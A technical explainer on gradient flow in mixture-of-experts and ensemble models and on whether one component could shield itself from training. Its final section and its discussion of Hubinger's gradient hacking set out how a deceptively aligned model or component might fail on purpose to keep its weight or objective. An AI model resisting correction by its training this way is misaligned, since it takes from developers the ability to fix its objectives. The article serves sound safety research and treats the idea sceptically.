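# Self-protection through mixture and ensemble weights in neural networks

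## Mixtures, routers and what self-protection would mean

Many neural networks contain several parts that process the same input in parallel. The network multiplies each part's output by a weight and adds the results. In an ensemble, the parts are whole models. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a design common among large language models, they are sub-networks inside a layer, and the network learns the weights during training along with its other parameters. Self-protection would mean that one part uses its influence over the weights to keep training from altering it, or to keep competing parts from improving. The idea comes from AI safety research and is largely hypothetical, but it would rely partly on ordinary effects that engineers have known about for decades.

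### How training changes a network

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it. Training runs the network on examples and computes a loss, a single number that grows as the outputs move away from the desired ones. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly while the others stayed fixed. Backpropagation computes this list efficiently by working back from the loss layer by layer, multiplying derivatives using the chain rule. Gradient descent then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats on new examples. The gradient describes only tiny changes, so it carries no information about better settings further away. Under plain gradient descent, a parameter whose derivative is zero stays where it is, however bad the network's answer was.

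### A token in a mixture-of-experts layer

Suppose component *i* turns an input *x* into an output *f<sub>i</sub>(x)*. The weighted combination is

$$y = \sum_i g_i(x)\, f_i(x)$$

where *g<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the mixing coefficient of component *i*. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, described a system of this family with several "expert" networks and a gating network, which people now usually call the router. They wanted to stop different subtasks from interfering with each other inside one network. If the router hands a case to one or a few experts and the answer is wrong, the corrections stay local to those experts and the router. Everything that follows about protection depends on the same locality.

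The router gives each expert a score *h<sub>i</sub>(x)*, and the softmax function turns the scores into coefficients:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{h_j(x)}}$$

The router's coefficients are positive and add up to one, so an expert can gain weight only if others lose it. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, reduced the computation needed at large scale with top-k routing, where the layer runs only the *k* experts with the highest scores and gives the rest a coefficient of zero. Backpropagation trains the experts and the router together.

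Take a language model that reads the token "bank" (a token is a word or a piece of one) in a layer with four experts and *k* = 2. Earlier layers have turned the token into a vector *x*. The router multiplies *x* by its own matrix and gets the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. Experts 1 and 2 go through, and the softmax over their two scores gives them coefficients of about 0.73 and 0.27. If outputs were single numbers, say 3 from expert 1 and −1 from expert 2, the layer would produce 0.73 × 3 − 0.27 × 1 = 1.92. (Real outputs are long vectors. Some designs, including the one that Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) set out in *RouterInterp*, apply the softmax to all four scores and then drop the losers without rescaling, which would leave 0.64 and 0.24.)

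Now suppose the ideal output was 2.5, and expert 3 would have produced that value if it had run. The training step doesn't reflect this, because experts outside the top *k* get no gradient from the token, as Li (2026) points out in the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*.

The router computes its coefficients from *x* before any expert runs, so expert 1 cannot alter its own coefficient for the current token. It can still affect routing indirectly. The layer adds the expert's output to the vector it passes upward, which later routers use as input. The output also affects the loss through which training updates the expert's own router, so it can change the expert's coefficient on future tokens.

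Large mixture-of-experts models leave most of their experts unused for any given token. According to Li, Kimi K2 uses eight of its 384 routed experts per token, with 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters active, and gpt-oss-120b uses four of its 128 experts.

Despite their name, experts are mostly not specialists in one subject. Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal vectors into features people can often interpret, to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would pick a given expert. They then grouped the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. A true specialist's features would all fall into one cluster, but the average expert's covered 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, compared with roughly 16.6 for a random assignment. These averages come from one layer in each model, and the clustering relies on machine-written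 descriptions of the features. Still, an expert seems to do a number of loosely related jobs rather than serve a single purpose, which is a reason to be cautious about treating it as something with interests to protect.

### When the combining happens

In the simplest kind of ensemble, each model is trained separately on its own loss, and a developer averages the models' answers after training, using fixed weights. No gradient passes through the average. A bad model can therefore make the combined answer worse, but it still receives the full training signal from its own errors and cannot reduce the signal another model receives.

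Joint training changes this even if the weights stay fixed, because the loss now applies to the blended output. Jacobs and colleagues noted that each component must then cancel whatever error the others leave, so a change in one component changes the error derivatives of all the others. Suppose the target is 10 and two equally weighted components output 20 and 0. Their average is 10, so the loss is zero and neither component changes, although each is wrong by 10.

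In an MoE, the coefficients change during training and differ between inputs, so a component can also lose its training signal because the router has stopped choosing it. Jacobs and colleagues also proposed a loss under which each expert must produce the whole answer instead of a share of it. With that loss, an expert gains weight on a case when its error is below the weighted average of all the experts' errors, and loses weight when its error is above it. To stay both inaccurate and influential, a component would have to counteract this tendency. *A toy model of gradient hacking* proposes that the component try to do this by failing on purpose, and failing worse as its rival gains weight.

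### Gradient hacking

The more general idea that a model might steer its own training goes back to a footnote in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper considers networks that internally search for outputs that score well on some objective of their own. It calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and points out that the network's objective need not match the loss it was trained on. The footnote suggests that a mesa-optimizer might try to "hack" its own gradient, for example by becoming more brittle if its objective changed, so that training would leave the objective unchanged.

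Hubinger expanded on this in the post *Gradient hacking* (2019). He defined gradient hacking as a deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer purposefully acting in ways that cause gradient descent to update it in a particular way. A deceptively aligned model does what the loss rewards only because doing so serves its own objective later.

A model might protect itself from modification for instrumental reasons, as a toy case from Hubinger and colleagues illustrates. An agent on a small grid has the objective of reaching corner B as often as possible over five runs. Training rewards corner A, and it can modify the agent only after the first two runs. If the agent heads for B at once, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. An objective that extends across parameter updates therefore gives the agent a reason to avoid modification,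 even if nobody built in a drive for self-preservation. The argument also requires the agent to have some model of what training selects for, and to expect the threat of modification to end at some point. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely.

A model can avoid modification by behaving well during training, which leaves nothing to correct. In the more ambitious strategy of gradient hacking, as Hubinger's post describes it, the model checks whether its objective is intact and fails badly if it is not. The model never actually has to fail, because the gradient measures the effect of small changes to one parameter at a time. Every small change to the objective would appear to raise the loss, so gradient descent would leave the objective where it is.

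It is doubtful that this would work. A later post, *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*, argues that a model probably cannot create new local optima (settings from which every small change makes the loss worse), because these are rare in landscapes with so many dimensions. Without one, gradient descent would eventually wear down the parameters behind the decision to hack. The post still argues that the effect could last long enough to matter, for instance until deployment. According to EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking*, people on the research group's Discord server tried to build an example by hand but found neither a good one nor a proof that none exists.

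Hubinger and colleagues warned that "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not a subagent inside it, so applying the argument to one expert or ensemble member extends it. This extension has a loose precedent. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes a common picture in which something makes the larger network's output worse whenever an inner objective goes unmet, so that gradient descent pushes the network toward meeting that objective. The post considers this framing confused, but a mixture at least makes the picture definite enough to examine, because it has separate components and explicit numbers that set how much each one counts.

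### Shielding and starvation

A component might benefit from the mixture or ensemble weights in two ways. In shielding, its own parameters receive little or no update even though the training loss does not reward its behaviour. In starvation, a rival receives too little gradient to improve because the component holds the weight or already fits the data.

Starving other components of gradient is different from shielding a component from its own updates, and the two can conflict. The coefficient that scales a component's output also scales the gradient it receives. An expert with nearly all the weight may therefore starve the other experts while training corrects its own mistakes at close to full strength. An expert with little weight barely changes, but it also barely affects the output. Starving the others could still help a component indirectly, since training is less likely to shift weight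 to an expert that never became good. That would preserve the component's weight in the mixture but would not by itself preserve what the component computes.

Starvation happens without any strategy. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the router tends to settle into giving large weights to the same few experts, because the favoured experts train faster, which makes the router favour them more. A small lead that arises by chance is enough to start the loop. The result is called routing collapse, which *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) describes as a small subset of experts attracting most tokens while many stay almost idle. Developers usually counter it with load balancing, rules that push the router to spread its choices. In 1991, Jacobs and colleagues trained mixtures of four or eight very simple experts to tell vowels apart, and all but two or three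 experts ended with coefficients of effectively zero on every case. These mixtures classified the vowels as accurately as ordinary networks and learned in about half as many passes through the data, so these idle experts were probably surplus.

Calling an effect strategic requires showing that the component behaves as it does *because* the behaviour protects it. *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* offers a usable criterion: the model has knowledge about possible courses of training that the training algorithm does not use, and it uses that knowledge to influence the course of its own training. The favoured expert in a routing collapse does not meet this criterion, because it needs no information about training. One could test for strategic behaviour by changing the training setup so that the behaviour no longer protected the component. If the component could detect the change, strategic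 behaviour should disappear or change form, while a by-product of the architecture would depend only on the mechanics.

A commenter under Hubinger's post argued that gradient hacking should cover patterns that exploit the training process without being deceptive optimizers, and compared them to cancer, which diverts a body's resources without planning to. Another replied that gradient descent gradually improves a single network rather than choosing among competing ones. That objection is weaker for a mixture, where experts compete for weight. But the first commenter's version still relied on subnetworks that contain an accurate model of the training process, which ordinary routing collapse does not require.

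The evidence therefore has to show whether a component can be influential, wrong by the training loss, and unchanged at the same time. Any two of these can easily occur together. An expert that the router never picks can be wrong and unchanged. An expert early in training is often influential and wrong, but gradient descent changes it. A component that already does what the loss rewards can be influential and unchanged. This includes the case that Hubinger and colleagues called "crystallizing", where a deceptive model performs so well in training that almost nothing acts on its hidden objective. That case may be dangerous, but there is no training error to correct, so the mixture weights are not protecting the model.

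"Wrong" also needs a careful definition. In the ensemble that averages 20 and 0, each member is wrong on its own, but a small change to either one would make the joint answer worse, so neither has an error to correct under the loss that trains them. The harder case for training would be a component whose parameters don't change even though the loss penalises its output on inputs where that output matters. "Unchanged" also depends on duration, since protection that eventually wears off could still outlast the training run.

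## How gradients are shared out in a weighted mixture

Whether a component can be influential and wrong yet stay unchanged depends first on how much of the loss gradient reaches it in a single training step, which the chain rule gives exactly. In an ordinary weighted blend of outputs, the weight that sets how much a component influences the output for a given input also scales the gradient it receives from that input. There are few exceptions, and most of them do little to protect the component from correction.

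### Blended outputs

Take the weighted sum $y = \sum_i g_i f_i$ and write $d = \partial L/\partial y$ for the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. This vector points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step tries to move *y* the opposite way. Component *i* affects *y* only through the term $g_i f_i$, so its parameters $\theta_i$ receive

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = g_i \; d \cdot \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial \theta_i}$$

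The error signal *d* is the same for every component. The last factor measures how strongly the component's output responds to its own parameters, and the mixing coefficient scales the product of the two. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) derives the same expression averaged over the training data.

The router's gradient takes one more step, because raising one score lowers every other coefficient. Under the softmax, a small increase in $h_i$ raises $g_i$ at the rate $g_i(1-g_i)$ and lowers each other $g_j$ at the rate $g_i g_j$. Multiplying each change by its effect on the loss, $d \cdot f_j$, and adding up gives

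$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = g_i \; d \cdot (f_i - y)$$

The bracket compares the component's output with the blend, *y*. If the output lies further than *y* in the direction that lowers the loss, the expression is negative and gradient descent raises the component's score; if it lies on the other side of *y*, the score falls. *Input Domain Aware MoE* (Hua, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same form for MoE layers in vision-language models, where the coefficient is multiplied by the difference between the expert's effect on the loss and the average effect of the active experts.

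### Two components and one target

Suppose the target is 1 and the loss is $(y-1)^2/2$, so $d = y - 1$. Component 1 outputs 0.6 and component 2 outputs 0.9. Component 2 is closer to the target, but component 1 holds most of the weight.

| | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.999 and 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Blended output | 0.63 | 0.6003 |
| Gradient at component 1's output | −0.333 | −0.399 |
| Gradient at component 2's output | −0.037 | −0.0004 |
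| Gradient at component 1's score | +0.010 | +0.00012 |
| Gradient at component 2's score | −0.010 | −0.00012 |

A negative gradient means that the training step raises the quantity, so both outputs rise and the router correctly shifts weight from component 1 to component 2. With the more lopsided weights, the router still shifts weight in the right direction, but the gradient is about 80 times smaller for the scores and about 90 times smaller for component 2's output.

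With two components, the score gradient simplifies to $g_1 g_2 \, d \cdot (f_1 - f_2)$ for component 1 and the negative of this for component 2. The product $g_1 g_2$ peaks at 0.25 when the weights are equal and falls to zero as either weight approaches one. Hua and colleagues describe the coefficient in front of the score gradient as an amplifier that gives stronger updates to experts that already have a high probability. This is correct for an expert whose weight is rising from a low value. As the weight approaches one, however, the amplification disappears because the blend becomes almost identical to the expert's own output, and the gradient depends on the difference between them.

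The weights move even less than the scores, because a change in a score has to pass through the softmax again before it changes a weight. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) shows that the matrix of softmax derivatives enters twice, once in computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores and once in converting the change in scores into a change in probabilities. In the example, if the scores are free parameters and the step size is 1, component 2's weight rises by about 0.0018 in the first case and about 0.00000024 in the second, a factor of roughly 7,500. How many steps such a deficit lasts depends on how the experts change in the meantime.

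Weights in use are often less extreme. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) combined separately trained adapters, small trainable additions to a frozen language model, and measured the weights when the router picked two per token. On a set of school mathematics problems the larger of the two weights averaged about 0.71. The paper takes this as close to choosing a single expert. For gradients it is nowhere near that: a pair at 0.71 and 0.29 has a product of 0.21, not far below the maximum, and the second expert gets almost a third of the error signal. (That figure covers only the two selected experts. The others got nothing.)

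### Influence and exposure

A small change in component *i*'s output changes the blend by $g_i$ times as much, and the gradient reaching that output is $g_i d$, where $d$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the blend. The ratio of gradient to influence is therefore $d$ for every component, so increasing a component's weight increases its influence and its gradient in the same proportion.

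A high weight may keep a component in the mixture, but it does not stop training from changing what the component computes. When component 1 has a weight of 0.999, the other component's gradient is almost zero and the router has nearly stopped changing, yet training still corrects component 1's output at 99.9% of full strength. Component 1's gradient grew in magnitude when it took over, from −0.333 to −0.399, partly because the better component no longer pulls the blend toward the target.

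Developers can break the link between an expert's influence on the output and its exposure to training updates by freezing its weights. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* proposes freezing all the experts and training only the router and a small adapter on the attention layers. Training then changes which expert runs but not what the expert computes, so the experts keep their full influence on the output while fully shielded from updates.

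Small gradients don't always produce small steps. AdamW, the optimiser in the fine-tuning runs of *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the recent size of its gradients. If a rival component's gradients are uniformly a thousand times too small, this division restores most of the lost step size, though it can't help when a gradient is exactly zero. It also doesn't restore the balance between inputs. If a component has a weight of 0.5 on some inputs and 0.001 on others, the first group will set the scale, and the second will still have almost no effect on its updates. The starvation in the example is therefore worst under plain gradient descent, or when the component has a large weight on other inputs.

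The gradient can also push a component away from the target, because the signal *d* depends on the blend, and the component's own output may be on the other side of the target. If component 2 in the example instead outputs 1.2, with the weights at 0.9 and 0.1, the blend is 0.66. This is still too low, so the gradient pushes component 2 further up, away from the target of 1. *Mixtures of Experts*, a set of lecture slides by Hinton, uses a picture of this situation to argue against training on an average. A dominant component with a large error can therefore push the others in the wrong direction as well as shrink their gradients, though at low weight the wrong push is as small as any other correction they receive.

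A component in an earlier layer might also gain influence through its output, which feeds the routers above it. Training can correct this influence too because, as Shazeer and colleagues point out, gradients flow back through the router to its input. If the component's output leads a later router to pick a poor expert, the score gradient $g_i \, d \cdot (f_i - y)$ flows back to the component and corrects it for that effect. The correction fades only when the later router puts nearly all its weight on one expert, since the score gradients are then close to zero. An earlier component that pushed a later router to that point would receive little correction for doing so.

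### Mixed probabilities

Many components output probabilities, for example over the next token. Let $p_i$ be the probability that component *i* gives to the right answer. The mixture gives it $P = \sum_i g_i p_i$, and the usual loss is $L = -\log P$. This is the earlier formula with $d = -1/P$. It becomes easier to read with the share of *P* that comes from component *i*:

$$r_i = \frac{g_i \, p_i}{\sum_j g_j \, p_j}$$

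By Bayes' rule, $r_i$ is also the probability that component *i* was the source, given that the mixture produced the right answer. It is called the posterior share, while $g_i$ is the prior, the router's guess before the answer is known. Substituting gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = -\, r_i \, \frac{\partial \log p_i}{\partial \theta_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = g_i - r_i$$

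Each component receives the gradient it would have had if trained alone, multiplied by its posterior share, $r_i$. The router moves each prior toward the posterior and stops when they agree. These are the gradients of the mixture that Jacobs and colleagues trained in 1991. *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, by Jacobs and Jordan, derives them with the signs reversed because it maximises the likelihood instead of minimising a loss. Its components each predict a value with a Gaussian distribution around it, so the gradient at the output is the component's own error times $r_i$, divided by the variance. *Mixtures-of-Experts* (Jacobs, 2008) sums the same expressions over all training cases and lets the variance adapt, which gives each component another way to scale its own corrections.

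If the 0.6 and 0.9 in the example are probabilities, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 again give *P* = 0.63. The posterior shares are 0.857 and 0.143, so component 2's share of the correction exceeds its weight, and the score gradients are +0.043 and −0.043. With weights of 0.999 and 0.001, component 2 is still severely starved, because its share is 0.0015 and the score gradients fall to 0.0005 in magnitude.

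Under the probability loss, a dominant component can keep a good rival's gradient small only while the dominant component itself performs tolerably well. Suppose component 1 keeps its weight of 0.999 but gives the right answer a probability of only 0.001, while component 2 still gives it 0.9. Component 2's posterior share rises to 0.47 and the gradient at its score becomes −0.47, nearly half the largest magnitude possible at that weight. In a squared-loss blend with outputs of 0.001 and 0.9, the score gradient would be only about 0.0009 in magnitude.

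The posterior share also changes which component learns most from a mistake. Jacobs and colleagues compared the probability loss with a simpler one; both require every expert to produce the whole answer. The simpler loss averages the experts' squared errors using the router's weights, so the gradient at expert *i*'s output is twice $g_i$ times its error. If two experts have equal weights and errors of 2 and 4, their gradients under the simpler loss have sizes 2 and 4, and the worse expert moves faster. Under the probability loss, the sizes are about 2 and 0.01. Jacobs and colleagues preferred the probability loss because early in training it adapts the best-fitting expert fastest, whereas the simpler loss adapts that expert slowest.

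The intended effect is specialisation. Jacobs and Jordan trained three experts of different sizes on a simulated retina showing one of nine objects in one of nine places. The network had to name either the object or the place, depending on a task signal given to the router and the experts. Naming the place needs only a single-layer network. In every simulation, the single-layer expert took over that task and one of the larger experts took over the other. The losing expert on each task went uncorrected because it was unsuited to that task and the router had stopped using it there.

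If the weights are fixed, the same arithmetic leaves a bad member in use and almost uncorrected. Suppose two members have fixed weights of one half, and they give the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001. The second member's posterior share is 0.0011, so training corrects it at about a thousandth of the strength it would apply to the member alone. Its predictions are almost entirely wrong, but they still make up half of the mixed distribution. This can happen without any strategic behavior by the member.

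The bad member receives little gradient partly because a probability near zero responds very weakly to the parameters behind it. When a model trains alone, the loss $-\log p_i$ has a slope of $-1/p_i$, which is huge near zero and exactly offsets the weak response. In the mixture the slope is $-1/P$, which is too small to offset it because the good member keeps *P* large. A learned router would quickly reduce the bad member's weight, since the gradient at that member's score is 0.5 − 0.0011, close to the largest value possible at that weight. The bad member is therefore protected only if the weights do not follow performance, or follow it too slowly.

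### Other ways for the correction to vanish

Saturated weights are the mildest exception. When one coefficient is near one and the rest are near zero, the router receives almost no gradient, even if it favors the wrong component. Xu and colleagues show that, with the experts held fixed, a router that puts all its weight on an inferior subset can be stationary, so the gradient does not restore weight to the excluded experts. Finite scores never produce a coefficient of exactly zero, so in practice the router changes very slowly instead of stopping. Saturation keeps the weights nearly fixed, but it does not protect the dominant component's own parameters from change, because the factor $g_i d$ in that component's gradient is then at its largest.

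A component's parameters could also stay unchanged, even when its weight and the error are both large, if the component is in a flat region where $\partial f_i/\partial \theta_i$ is zero. This is unlikely in typical experts, because most end in a linear layer, which multiplies a vector of internal activations by a trainable matrix. If the expert's output is not zero, then either some activation is non-zero, and the matrix entries attached to it receive a gradient, or the output comes from a trainable constant, which receives all of $g_i d$. Earlier parameters can be stuck, for example behind units that output zero for every input, but training can still change the output through the last layer.

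A component that ends in a squashing function is more vulnerable. A logistic output unit, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, is almost flat at its extremes, so a squared loss gives it very little gradient when it is confidently wrong. Single networks have long had this problem, and the mixture weights do not cause it.

Errors can also cancel, because a training step adds the gradients of all the examples in a batch. A component that is too high on half of them and too low on the other half may receive a total gradient of zero. This happened early in the vowel experiment of Jacobs and colleagues. The router at first gave all experts equal weight, so each expert received errors from all four vowel classes in about equal numbers, and all of them moved toward the single dividing line that works best if one expert has to handle every class. They separated only after some experts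 began to receive more error from one pair of classes than from the other.

The router affects whether gradients cancel because it sets how much each example counts in an expert's summed gradient. An expert that has settled on a compromise between examples is balanced for one particular set of coefficients, so a change in routing upsets the balance. For a component to stay wrong without its parameters moving, its weighted errors would have to keep offsetting each other in every parameter as batches and coefficients changed. This happens easily in a component with too few parameters to fit all its cases. Lasting cancellation of large errors is unlikely in a large component, because most of its parameters respond differently to different inputs.

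### Experts that did not run

Top-k routing replaces small coefficients with zeros. An unselected expert has $g_i = 0$, so its parameters receive no task gradient from that token, however good or bad its output would have been. Weight decay, which shrinks parameters regardless of the loss, may still move them. The effect on the expert's score depends on a seemingly minor design choice.

In one design, the layer rescales the selected coefficients so that they add up to one. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) gives this form when it describes top-k routing as the most prevalent mechanism for sparse selection. *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) proves that this is the same as taking the softmax over the selected scores alone, because the coefficients share a denominator that the rescaling cancels.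 All the formulas for blended outputs then hold among the selected experts. The other experts' scores do not enter the output, so they receive no gradient.

In the other design the layer takes the softmax over all the scores and drops the losers without rescaling. The unselected scores still sit in the denominator, so they do receive a gradient, namely

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = -\, g_i \; d \cdot y$$

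with $g_i$ the coefficient before the cut. This is the earlier formula with $f_i$ set to zero. The router gets a gradient as though the expert had run and produced nothing. (Hua and colleagues give unselected experts no score gradient in their formula, which is exact only for layers that rescale.)

In the earlier example of the token "bank", the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the two selected experts output 3 and −1. The ideal output is 2.5, which expert 3 would have produced. With the loss again half the squared error, the rescaled layer sends a gradient of −0.42 to expert 1's output, −0.15 to expert 2's, and nothing to expert 3 or its score. Without rescaling, the layer outputs 1.69 and expert 3's score receives a gradient of +0.12. Training therefore lowers expert 3's score, even though its output would have been ideal. Lowering that score raises the coefficients of the experts that did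 run, which moves the layer's output up toward 2.5. But the step does not take expert 3's output into account, because the layer never computed it.

With *k* = 1, the softmax has to come before the selection. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) notes that the softmax of a single score is always 1, so it has no gradient. A router with a rescaled top-1 weight therefore learns nothing from the task loss. *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (2025) takes the softmax first in its top-1 model "to maintain gradient flow", and after the selection in all its other models, where that order gave equal or better results.

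The unrescaled top-1 weight gives the router a gradient, but a poor one. In the two-component example with *k* = 1 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, only component 1 runs, the output is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the gradient at component 1's score is −0.025. Training now raises the score of the worse component and lowers that of the better one, whereas the full blend did the reverse. The gradient reflects only that more of component 1 would be better than less of it. According to *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022), Shazeer and colleagues conjectured that routing to more than one expert was necessary because the network could then compare experts on the same example. Later work found top-1 routing competitive anyway, so good performance evidently doesn't require this comparison. Without it, though, the selected component is never compared directly with the others on the tokens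 it receives. The others can displace it only through the effects of other tokens, routing noise or load balancing.

Researchers have tried to supply the missing part of the router's gradient. DenseMixer, a method that *ProbMoE* (2026) describes, runs every expert during training and computes the router's gradient as if all of them had been selected, although the forward output still uses only the selected ones. In the "bank" example, if expert 4 would have output 0, this changes the gradient at expert 3's score from +0.12 to −0.04, and the router starts to move toward the right expert. However, running every expert uses the computation that sparse routing was meant to save. *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (2023) approximates the missing part using the output of only one expert. *Principled Top-$k$ Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (2026) still describes discrete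 selection as an obstacle to training routers, and finds that many existing remedies are heuristics or give unselected items no signal. These methods improve what the router learns about unselected experts, but an expert that stays unselected may still get no gradient for its own parameters.

Under top-k routing, an expert that is not selected for a token receives no task-loss gradient from that token, which shields whatever the expert would have done there from correction by the task loss. The expert also has no effect on the layer's output for that token, so top-k routing makes the trade-off between influence and exposure sharper but does not remove it.

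### Hidden on some inputs, influential on others

In a blend with constant coefficients, a component with a weight of 0.3 counts for 0.3 and receives 0.3 of the correction on every input. The weights can make these shares vary between inputs only if they depend on the input, as they do when a router sets them. An expert may have a coefficient of zero on inputs of type A and close to one on inputs of type B, so that training corrects its behaviour on B and leaves its behaviour on A alone. In a mixture of probabilities, the posterior share varies with the input even when the weights are constant, as the case of the two fixed halves showed. A component can also contain switches, such as units that are active only on some inputs, which act like a small internal router.

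The arrangement with A and B gives the expert very little advantage by itself. The expert's behaviour on A is not corrected, but it is not used either. That behaviour can matter only if the expert's weight on A rises later, once training has ended or the corrections have become too small to undo the behaviour. Alternatively, B has to consist of inputs that training rarely or never presents, so that the expert gets its weight from the router's generalisation, which no loss has checked. Both routes depend on a change between training and use, and the expert has no direct control over either because the router reads the token before the expert runs.

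The uncorrected behaviour is also unstable. The same parameters usually serve A and B, so every correction on B also shifts what the expert would do on A, and the loss on A does not control the direction of that shift. An expert could preserve a particular behaviour on A only by storing it in parameters that have little effect on B.

Designers can narrow the gap by keeping some experts switched on for every token. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* does this with "condenser experts", which always run but keep an input-dependent coefficient, and proves a lower bound on their gradients. If the coefficient is at least ε on at least a fraction *q* of the inputs, the expert's average gradient size is at least *q*ε times the average it would have on those inputs at full weight. With a coefficient of at least 0.1 on half the inputs, the guaranteed minimum is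 5% of that full-weight average. The bound applies to the sizes of single-example gradients, so the sum over a batch can still be smaller if those gradients partly cancel. It also allows the coefficient to be almost zero on the other half of the inputs.

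## The argument that a component could keep its weight by failing on purpose

The gradient formulas for a weighted mixture treat each component's output as fixed while the router's weights change. If a component performed worse whenever its weight fell, the gradient on the weights would gain an extra term, which could push the weights in the opposite direction. The post *A toy model of gradient hacking* constructs such a case, in which gradient descent moves weight from a perfect model to a worse one.

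### The toy model

The mixture contains a good model, whose loss is 0, and a worse model, which has a different objective and so never reaches 0. The good model has weight *w* and the worse one 1 − *w*. The post assumes that the worse model knows these weights exactly and varies how badly it performs according to them. Its loss is then a function *f*(*w*), which the post calls its loss-modulating function. (In this section *f* stands for a loss, not an output.) The total loss is the weighted sum of the two losses, and since the good model adds nothing,

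$$L(w) = (1-w)\,f(w), \qquad \frac{dL}{dw} = (1-w)\,f'(w) - f(w)$$

The term −*f*(*w*) is the ordinary benefit of taking weight away from a bad model. The other term is the extra damage the bad model does in response. If the derivative is positive, raising *w* raises the total loss, so gradient descent lowers *w* and the bad model gains weight.

The two terms cancel exactly when *f*(*w*) = *c*/(1 − *w*), because the component's loss then grows as fast as its weight shrinks and the total stays at *c*. Subtracting a small constant tips the balance:

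$$f(w) = \frac{e+s}{1-w} - s \quad\Rightarrow\quad L(w) = e + s\,w$$

Here *e* is the worse model's loss when it holds all the weight, and *s* is how steeply the total loss rises as the good model gains weight. Gradient descent takes *w* to zero and settles at a loss of *e*, although deleting the worse model would give 0. A commenter under the post found other functions that work, and the author agreed that this family is only a subset of them. In every case, the component's loss must grow faster than its weight shrinks.

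The table below gives the numbers for *e* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.05. The last column applies if the component's loss cannot exceed 1.

| Worse model's weight | Its own loss | Total loss | Total loss with a cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.117 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| 0.01 | 14.95 | 0.1495 | 0.010 |

The cap matters because the component reaches the maximum loss of 1 when its weight falls to 0.15/1.05, or about 14%. Below that weight its loss can't rise any further, so the total loss is 1 − *w* and descent removes the component. The slope against the component below 14% is 1, which is 20 times the slope of 0.05 in its favour above 14%.

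A component could keep a small share of the mixture with a lower loss than it would need to keep control of it. Suppose it performs as well as it can while its weight is above 10% and fails increasingly only below that. Training then reduces its weight to 10% and stops, since any further cut would raise the total loss. At 10%, the component contributes only 0.01 to the total loss, so it needs a loss of about 1 to hold its position when its weight has fallen to 1%.

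The author was explicit that the post doesn't explain how such a model would arise or how it would compute *f*. It asks how well a gradient hacker could do if one already existed. For a component of a real network to get the same result, it would need:

- enough weight, when the behaviour first appears, for its failures to matter;
- a loss that rises sufficiently when it fails, given how the network combines outputs;
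- an accurate signal of its current weight;
- a differentiable path from that weight, through the signal, to its own output;
- parameters for the failing rule that training changes much more slowly than it changes the weight.

The behaviour would count as strategic only if the component also used knowledge about its training, rather than following a rule it had acquired by accident, but the algebra is the same in both cases.

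### When failing raises the loss enough

A mixture's loss is usually not the weighted sum of its components' losses. A commenter gave a counterexample with three data points on the line *Y* = *X* + 1. One component predicts *X* and the other *X* + 2, so each has a total squared error of 3. With equal weights, the mixture predicts *X* + 1, so its loss is 0, while the weighted sum of the components' losses is 3.

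The author had claimed that under squared error a mixture's loss is never below that of any component. After this example the author withdrew the claim, accepted that the toy model would not apply to such a task, and could not give a concrete case where the losses add up. The author still tentatively conjectured that the weighted sum is a rough approximation for subnetworks of large networks trained on complex tasks.

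However, the toy model does fit some cases exactly. The simpler of the two losses that Jacobs and colleagues compared in 1991 averages the experts' squared errors using the router's weights, which is the toy model's total loss. Mixed probabilities come close. Suppose the good component gives the right answer a probability of 1 and the worse one gives it *p*. The mixture misses the right answer with probability (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*), and the usual loss rises whenever this product does. The toy condition therefore holds exactly, with the component's chance of being wrong, 1 − *p*, in place of *f*. That chance can't exceed 1, so the cap in the table is the natural limit for a component that outputs probabilities, and the 14% threshold applies to a component whose best *p* is 0.9.

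The component's own loss can be very large, since −log *p* has no upper limit, but this doesn't help it keep its weight. At a weight of 1% and a loss of 14.95, the weighted sum of the losses would be 0.1495, but the mixture's actual loss is −log 0.99, or about 0.01, because the good component supplies nearly all the probability.

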